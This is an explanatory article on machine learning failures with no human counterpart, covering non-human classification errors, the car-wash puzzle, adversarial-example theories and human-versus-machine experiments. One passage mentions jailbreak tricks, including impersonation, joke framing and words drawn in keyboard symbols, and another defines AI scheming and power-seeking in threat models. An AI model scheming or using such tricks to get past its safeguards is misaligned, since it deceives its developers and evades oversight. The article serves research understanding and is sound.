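# Machine learning failure modes that have no counterpart in human misbehavior

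## What it means for a failure to have no human counterpart

Machine learning systems make some mistakes that people rarely or never make. Someone sorting photographs of dogs may confuse a Siberian husky with a malamute, because the two breeds look alike. An image classifier can confuse them too, but it may also call a dog a cat, with high confidence, even when a person could easily tell that it was a dog. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) draws this contrast and calls mistakes like mistaking a dog for a cat non-human errors.

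Such errors matter for safety because people have designed safeguards around human mistakes, and other kinds of mistakes may get past them. Some accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe also describe the AI as something like a human wrongdoer, so they may overlook failures that don't resemble human wrongdoing.

### Training, tokens and copies

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training sets the weights. In the simplest case, developers collect examples with known answers, such as photographs of dogs labelled by breed, and choose a loss, which is a formula that turns each of the model's answers into a penalty. The training program runs the model on some examples, computes the loss, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight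 slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this step many times. Developers don't write a description of what a dog looks like into the model, and nobody can simply read one off the finished weights.

The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose a photograph shows a husky and the model gives "husky" 60%. The penalty is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, whether the other 40% went to "malamute" or to "Persian cat". Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates consider this the core of the problem, because the formula does not treat the cat as a worse answer than the malamute. It can only be part of the explanation, because most of the mistakes in their own test of pet photographs were between breeds of the same species, and models trained with this loss still tend to confuse breeds that look alike.

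Language models, the systems behind chatbots, read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives each token as a number from a fixed vocabulary, without its spelling. It assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Some vocabularies contain glitch tokens, which almost never appeared in training and which the model handles erratically. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Most then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called a reward, although the model receives nothing. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour the developers did not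 mean to encourage.

After training, a model's weights are stored in a file that a company can load onto thousands of machines to serve millions of users at once. The copies do not always give the same answer, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, but they all share any flaw in the weights. Two nurses from the same school, by contrast, have separate histories and separate bad habits. In a set of lecture slides, *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, Baeza-Yates (2026) says that many people lack common sense and make similar mistakes, but that human errors are noisy while AI errors are systematic by design.

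### Human mistakes and the safeguards around them

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes the patterns people have learned to expect in one another's errors. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, so someone who makes one calculus mistake is likely to make others. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They also often show signs of ignorance where they make mistakes, so a person who gets calculus problems wrong will also tend to answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus.

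Institutions have designed their safeguards around these patterns of human error. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments to make sure none stays inside the patient. Double-entry bookkeeping and courts of appeal also guard against human error. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models do not err in the ways these safeguards assume. Their errors seem to fall at random across topics, and their false statements sound as confident as their true ones. A business that uses a model to analyse a product's profits would have to check that the model handles even basic concepts, such as money, correctly.

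The essay gives no measurements, and later work supports it unevenly. The evidence on signs of ignorance is strong for at least one kind of task, predicting experimental results. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked human experts and 15 language models to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and to rate how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 20% of the time overall, and the models between 14% and 26%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings to decide which of their predictions to act on, but it could not use the models' ratings this way.

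The claim that AI errors do not cluster has held up less well. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) collected faulty outputs from five small open models and had a larger model write short programs, called filters, to recognise recurring mistakes. When the smallest model wrote TypeScript code, three filters caught 75% of its faulty programs. For another model on the same task, the top three caught none. The patterns were also largely specific to each model. On a different coding task, filters caught 69% of the faulty outputs from the model they were derived from and 24% of those from other models. These findings are compatible with Schneier and Sanders's account, because they were writing about clustering by topic, while Kim and colleagues measured clustering by type of mistake. An inspector can look for repeated mistakes, but only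 after studying the particular model.

Models also have difficulty with some of the same cases that people do. In a small side analysis, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that five models disagreed with the human label on 4% to 10% of cases that annotators found clear, and on 24% to 48% of cases they were unsure about. Part of the increase arises because the labels for the unsure cases are themselves doubtful.

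Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the oddness is more human than it looks. A small change in the wording of a request can change a model's answer completely, but pollsters know that wording can do the same to the public's answers. Models favour familiar names, such as "America", even when the question concerns more exotic places, which resembles the human habit of judging by whatever comes to mind first. Some of the best tricks for getting a model to break its rules are also used by swindlers on people, such as posing as someone else or passing the request off as a joke. Other tricks wouldn't work on a person. For example, one group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of keyboard symbols.

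### Counting non-human errors

The notion of a non-human error, meaning a decision by a model that defies common sense, goes back to a 2022 workshop paper by Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar, *The Relevance of Non-Human Errors in Machine Learning*. Counting such errors requires a stricter rule. For pet photographs, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates count every confusion of a cat with a dog as non-human and every confusion of breeds within a species as human-like. Their classifier made 4,280 errors on 18,500 photographs from the web, and 1,843 of them (43%) confused a cat with a dog. According to Baeza-Yates's slides, the 2022 work found a far smaller share, 8 errors out of 241, with the same number of cat and dog breeds. The share evidently depends a good deal on the model and the test photographs.

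The rule's users acknowledge that it labels some human errors as non-human. For skin lesions, they count any confusion of a malignant lesion with a benign one as non-human, while noting that people make some of these errors too. This suits their purpose of catching harmful errors, but it makes the label depend on a mistake's severity as much as its strangeness. They also list as a limitation that the rule is based only on the outcome and not on how the model reached it, for instance by using texture where a person would have used shape.

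### Three tests for a human counterpart

A human counterpart is a human failure that matches a machine failure in its trigger, its cause or its pattern of occurrence. A failure can match in one of these respects and not in another, so each needs a test of its own:

- Trigger: does the same input or situation make people fail in the same way?
- Cause: do people fail for the same reason?
- Pattern: does the failure occur when, where and as often as human safeguards expect?

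The trigger test is the easiest to run, because researchers can give people and machines the same task. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. It has no human counterpart by trigger if people still answer correctly. The cause test is harder, because the reasons for a mistake are rarely visible in either people or models. The pattern test matters most for safety in practice, because the pattern of mistakes affects whether second opinions, examinations and expressions of doubt still work as safeguards.

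All three depend on which people are chosen for the comparison. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) criticises researchers who take "human accuracy" to be whatever number an improvised test on some group of people produces. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the often-cited human error rate was 5.1%, but a more careful study later produced very different results.

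In February 2026 a puzzle spread on social media that asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked 53 models the question ten times each. Five chose driving every time and 33 never did. The survey company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose driving.

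Judged by its trigger, the failure has a partial human counterpart, since more than a quarter of the people also got it wrong. Some of them may have answered hastily, as they were choosing between two buttons and had little reason to reflect. Careful people do better. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained volunteers judged 100 questions with a similar hidden requirement and respected it 96.5% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well they do, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which the volunteers largely agreed.

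On the cause, Li and colleagues have unusually direct evidence about the models. They took seven models with public weights, varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and computed how strongly each model preferred walking, as

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive).

A model that understood that the trip required the car would keep *s* below zero at every distance. In all seven models, *s* fell as the distance grew, in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense. The need to bring the car only lowered *s* by a roughly constant amount. Six models therefore chose walking for short distances and switched to driving at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh answered correctly, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

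Ignorance does not seem to explain the failure. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that were impossible to carry out and full of distracting numbers. The best model avoided the trap in only 54.8% of them, though Wu and colleagues had selected the requests for how well they exposed failures. When asked about the same facts without the misleading task, the models could often supply the common sense they had failed to use. People also sometimes overlook something they know because a vivid detail distracts them. Li and colleagues varied the distance only for models, so it is unknown whether this happened to the people who chose walking.

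The pattern of the failure looks much less human. A common safeguard against individual error is to ask several people. If each has a 28.5% chance of being wrong, and they err independently, a majority of eleven people will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Asking one of Wunderlich's 33 consistently wrong models eleven times would probably change nothing. Switching models would have helped little, since 42 of the 53 chose walking on a first try. Competence at other tasks didn't rule out the failure either, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both capable at programming, were among the 33.

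### Threat models and two separate claims

A threat model is a written account of how a system could cause serious harm, which developers and governments use to decide what to test and guard against. Threat models for advanced AI often include scheming and power-seeking. An AI schemes when it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. It seeks power when it acquires money, computing resources or influence beyond what its task requires, usually because these would help with almost any goal. In a human-style threat model, the AI does harm as a person might, by deceiving others or seeking power for a goal of its own. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to a whole society, though researchers who ask experts for probabilities need a more exact threshold.

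The claim that some machine failures have no human counterpart is separate from the claim that human-style threat models miss a catastrophic risk from such failures. Experiments and incident records can show that the failures exist, but a strange failure may do little damage, as when a chatbot tells someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash. The claim about catastrophe also requires a believable path from the failure to very large harm, and evidence that existing threat models and the safeguards based on them do not already cover that path.

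Safeguards designed against a scheming AI may also stop one that is merely erratic. For example, a rule that a person must approve every dangerous action applies whatever led the AI to propose it. But tests for lies or hidden goals would find nothing in a system that has neither. Thousands of copies with the same flaw could also take the same harmful action at the same time, and an investigator would find no plan behind it.

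## Mathematical explanations of adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are among the few strange machine failures with an exact mathematical definition. Researchers have proposed many explanations but still do not agree on one. Four of the most developed explanations each attribute the failure to a different cause: the near-linearity of the models, patterns in the training data, the way networks store concepts, and the shape of the set of images a model assigns to each class.

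### Definition and robust accuracy

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of photographs in ten classes, such as cat, dog and truck. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels, so it is stored as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1.

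Let *x* be such a list, let *k* be its correct class, and let *p*(*c* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to class *c*. An adversarial perturbation is a list of changes, δ, that meets two conditions:

- the class with the highest *p*(*c* | *x* + δ) is not *k*;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The altered image *x* + δ is the adversarial example. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and the largest size allowed is ε. The most common measure of size is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change every number by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

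The limit on the size of the change is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still classify the altered image correctly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) state this requirement directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The formula includes only the size limit, on the assumption that a small enough change won't affect human judgement.

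A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such perturbation exists. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run strong attack programs and count the images on which all of them fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these fail. The standard set of attacks is AutoAttack, which combines four methods, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by how well they withstand it.

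Ordinary training provides almost no protection. One ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its robust accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under attack, was 0%. The main defence is adversarial training, in which images are altered to fool the model as it learns, and the model is trained to classify them correctly. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 98 defended models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list and found an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model reached 75.28%, and it classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a model that uses randomness instead of adversarial training, but that figure comes from a version of AutoAttack for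 randomised models, so it is not directly comparable.

### Discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). A neural network is built from layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. For a given image, the researchers searched for the smallest change δ that would make the network choose a particular wrong class. They found a barely visible one for every image and every network they tried. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that the image classifier AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

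Random changes did far less harm than adversarial ones. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them barely readable to people. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Some perturbations also transferred, meaning that they fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on different images. In tests on six models trained on handwritten digits, perturbations made for one model caused error rates of 2% to 87% in another, depending on the pair. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. This explains why random noise is fairly harmless, but not why separately trained networks would have pockets in the same places.

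### Linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too simply. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Suppose an attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every number that has a negative weight by ε. All the effects then push the score the same way, and it rises by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is how many numbers there are. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255 and *m* = 0.05, the shift is

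(8/255) × 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 4.8.

Each number contributes less than 0.002 to this total. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a cat, an attack that lowers it by 4.8 cuts the model's probability for "cat" from 90% to about 7%.

The same arithmetic explains why noise does so little. If each number moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. When all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is ε × *m* × √*n*, or about 0.09.

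Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that most come close, because developers prefer designs that are easy to train. They tested the idea with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ*J*).

Here *J* is the loss, and ∇ₓ*J* shows whether slightly raising each input number would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits that people could still read easily, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

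The linear account predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between models. The direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact starting point, so the same perturbation should work on any model with similar weights, and models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on attacked images that both got wrong, and found that they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, the agreement was 54.3%. That network got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

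The account also predicts confident answers to meaningless inputs, because a linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data. When the researchers gave a deep network 10,000 images of pure noise, it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98% of them.

Later evidence counts against a strict version of the account. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they are exactly linear within small regions and bend at the borders. If strict linearity explained adversarial examples, an image and its altered version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the borders exactly and found that the two lay in different regions, with more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Salvatore and colleagues add that strict linearity does not explain why attacks work better when they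 take many small steps, recalculating the direction each time, than when they take a single step. A looser version may still hold, since many small effects can add up even along a path that bends.

### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training data. These patterns predict a photograph's label well, but people do not notice them, and a small change to the image can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor patterns people notice, such as a tail, over ones they don't.

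Their definitions use two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Writing E for the average over images:

- a feature is useful if E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label;
- it is robustly useful if E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] is also above zero, where the minimum is over all the changes δ that an attacker may make.

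A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its agreement with the label.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They altered each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog, for instance, might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

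In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call dogs cats and fail on real photographs. The new network still classified 43.7% of them correctly, so the small perturbations must have contained real information about what distinguishes one class from another.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on that set produced a network with good accuracy under adversarial attack. This is evidence that robustness depends on the training data and not just the training method.

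On this account, perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. Results from five network designs fit this explanation. Designs that learned better from the apparently mislabelled images were fooled more often by perturbations made for the original network. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the account does not cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. These did not transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

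If defended models give up useful patterns, they should also lose accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel found that defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than undefended models of the same or a similar design.

### Superposition

The next explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Many researchers who study networks' internals think that a layer represents a concept, such as "fur", as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers that its units produce. They also call these concepts features, but here the word refers to something inside the network, not a pattern in the image. A layer with *d* units can have only *d* directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than *d* features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

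Overlap causes interference. Let **v**ᵢ be the direction for feature *i*, with length 1, and let *a*ᵢ be how active that feature is. If the layer's state is **h** = *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + …, then reading off feature *j* gives

**v**ⱼ · **h** = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(**v**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ), summed over all *i* other than *j*.

The sum is the interference from other features. It stays small in an ordinary image because few features are active, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker raises each one's activation by 0.1, the target's reading rises by 0.5 even though nothing in the image corresponds to the target.

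Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data, and models with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control or directly measure superposition in ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, so they trained a second model to break its activations down into separate features. This worked better on more robust versions of the network, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

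Stevinson and colleagues made more exact predictions. In their toy task, a network compresses evidence for several classes into a narrow layer, and the most efficient way to turn class *j* into class *k* is

δ ∝ **W**ᵀ(**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ),

where **W** holds the weights leading into the narrow layer, and **w**ⱼ and **w**ₖ are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. The perturbations that an attack program found pointed almost exactly this way, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Transfer depended on how similarly two networks had arranged their features. It was 5% when the training data left the arrangement open and 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. When the layer had room for every class at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

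The evidence from image classifiers was weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues represented ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

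*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with the one based on non-robust features. Elimadi gave toy models 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. At every setting he tried, adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to pack together. Ordinary models kept all 100 in two of the four settings. The setup partly favours this result, since a perturbation of a fixed size obscures a weak signal more easily than a strong one. The models also reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying them.

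### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues consider every image that a model would assign to a class, including images that no camera would ever take. They call this set the model's perceptual manifold for the class *c*:

PM = {*x* in [0,1]ᴰ : *p*(*c* | *x*) > *p*₀}.

*D* is the number of values that describe an image, and the threshold *p*₀ is usually 0.9. At that threshold, the manifold for "cat" contains every possible image that the model labels "cat" with more than 90% probability.

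To sample from the set, the researchers start with random noise and adjust it repeatedly to raise the probability of the class until it passes the threshold. They then estimate in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio:

*d* = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

The λs are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the samples along *D* perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 10 if it is spread equally over ten.

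The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the model and about 20 for photographs. The gap was wider for larger images. An ordinary ImageNet classifier had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the manifold for a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as the manifold for "a photo of a bedroom".

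A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every point, so a photograph of a dog is likely to lie near the manifold for "cat". Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the manifold is a randomly placed ellipsoid with *d* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²,

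where *R* is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For CIFAR-10 images, this is about 500 when *d* is small, nearly as far apart as two random images. It falls to about 50 when *d* is as large as possible. The toy model gets the direction of the effect right but not its full size, because changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of only about 3.

The researchers then tested two predictions on 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had manifolds of lower dimension. Lower-dimensional manifolds lay farther from random images, with squared distances ranging from near zero to about 600. Even in the most robust networks, the manifolds had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifolds for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and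 some samples from them looked like the animals. Samples from nearly all the other manifolds looked like noise.

These are correlations across existing networks, and adversarial training may change more than the dimension of the manifold. A stronger test would reduce the dimension directly and check whether robust accuracy rose. The measurements of dimension and distance also overlap. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction, so if a network classifies noise as a cat after a tiny adjustment, the samples will have nearly the full dimension and will also be close to their starting points.

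### How the accounts fit together

The linearity and superposition explanations are largely compatible. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, near-linear behaviour makes gradient-based attacks possible, and superposition determines which directions do the most harm. Part of the manifold result also appeared earlier in work on the linear explanation, where Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network would confidently label noise as digits.

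To explain the experiment with mislabelled images, Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features, so a network trained on these images learns something about the real classes. Superposition also predicts that robustness reduces accuracy, because a network that packs in fewer features has less capacity. The accuracy losses that Bunzel measured therefore do not help to choose between superposition and non-robust features.

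The two accounts differ over the source of the weakness. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to patterns in the data that are fragile in themselves, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how a network stores it. One way to decide would be to remove superposition from a network trained on real photographs. If adversarial examples remained, fragile patterns in the data would be a likely cause. Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition in their toy task and the adversarial examples disappeared, but the toy data contained no fragile patterns.

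Salvatore and colleagues raise a different objection to the non-robust features account. They argue that if reliance on such features were the whole problem, robust networks would only have to ignore certain features, but their entire perceptual manifolds shrink. Elimadi's result suggests a possible reply, because a network that drops most of its features may also respond to fewer directions in the input, though he did not measure perceptual manifolds.

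None of the four accounts explains the failure as an accident in one particular network, so safeguards that check one network's answer against those of others may also fail. Goodfellow and colleagues combined the answers of twelve separately trained networks, and the group misclassified 91.1% of images when the attack was designed against all twelve and 87.9% when it was designed against only one.

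### What the theories leave open about people

These accounts explain why networks are sensitive to small changes, but none includes a model of human vision, so they cannot establish that such changes don't cause similar errors in people. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people chose which changes to an image should not matter.

It is also unclear why people would fail to notice non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) mentions that human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that people may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. If eyesight is the reason, the difference between people and machines may come more from their sensors than from how they learn. People may also be able to make sense of some of these patterns. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in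 Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the perturbations from several networks revealed shapes that people could recognise, such as a frog.

The comparison of manifolds has a similar gap, because Salvatore and colleagues sampled from all possible images for the networks but used collections of photographs for people. People also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with added noise, so the images that a person would accept as a cat probably vary in more than 10 or 20 directions, though how many more is unknown. Experiments that show people and machines the same altered images could test whether a perturbation made for a machine also influences human judgement.

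## Experiments that give people and machines the same task

The most direct way to look for a human counterpart to a machine failure is to give people and machines the same images or puzzles. Many of these experiments use adversarial images and find that perturbations made to fool networks also influence people, though usually far more weakly. Others use blurred photographs, faces or abstract puzzles that were not designed to fool machines.

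### Adversarial images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked 38 people to sort photographs into two classes. Each session used one pair of classes, either cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph stayed on the screen for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that limited how long people could process the image. At this speed people make errors even on unaltered photographs, so the experiment could detect a small increase in errors.

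The researchers chose perturbations that were likely to fool people. They computed each one against ten networks at once, since a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They gave each network a filter that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. They also changed pixel brightness by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People could see these changes but, with enough time, still generally recognised the object.

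As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. A flipped perturbation is just as strong, but it no longer lines up with the photograph. Flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while attacks with unflipped ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with unflipped perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect did not appear in everyone. Elsayed and colleagues counted each person separately for each pair of classes and found that accuracy was lower with unflipped perturbations than with flipped ones in 61 of 91 cases.

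In another test, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they had to answer "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane that researchers had altered so that networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the networks' label more than half the time, so the alterations did more than make the photographs harder to see. The bias was statistically clear only when people answered quickly.

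Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why more time protects people. The brain's many feedback connections, which their networks lacked, may correct a first impression. Alternatively, people may remain vulnerable to perturbations that nobody can find with such networks. Extra time does not remove the effect entirely. When Veerabadran and colleagues let about 50 people look at cats and dogs for as long as they liked, the error rate was 13.5% for adversarial images and 8.9% for control images. They suggest that large perturbations may sometimes hide the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog.

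### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out how a machine had classified images. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of these, they told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some images and asked them to guess the answers. Many of the images were fooling images, which are meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labeled as a bagel. These are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they are not made by altering a photograph that the network classified correctly. Other experiments used altered digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects.

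In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random one, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone mostly emphasised the share of people who beat chance, which was 98% in that experiment and 88% in one with 48 labels to choose from.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that this measure exaggerates the agreement. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 images will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of blindfolded people would agree with it. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people chose the machine's label:

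| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, all labels at once | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
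| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People do better than chance in every row, but they may get there by elimination. Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the fooling images, each with four labels. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. One image contained a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano, and people had to choose among a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network chose from 1,000 labels and was more than 99% confident in its label for each image.

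Agreement also depended on how the researchers made the images. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images that networks classified confidently. For every image, people chose the networks' label no more often than chance.

A forced-choice experiment can reveal information that people detect but would normally ignore. Because it offers only a few answers and no "none of these" option, it cannot show that people would make the machine's mistake if they could answer freely. Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably did not recognise most of the objects. They compare the task to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one. They also point out that an image classifier cannot express the difference between looking like a dog and being one, since it too must choose from a fixed list.

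### Subtle perturbations with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph, each altered slightly in a different way, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen until the person answered. Three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used changes of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0–255 scale.

On average, people chose the version that the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the experiment. The bias grew with the size of the change but was detectable even at 2. In one of the three experiments, the researchers altered a photograph once towards a cat and once towards a truck, for instance. They asked in some blocks of trials which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. The preferred version changed with the question, which is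 hard to explain by sharpness or visible damage.

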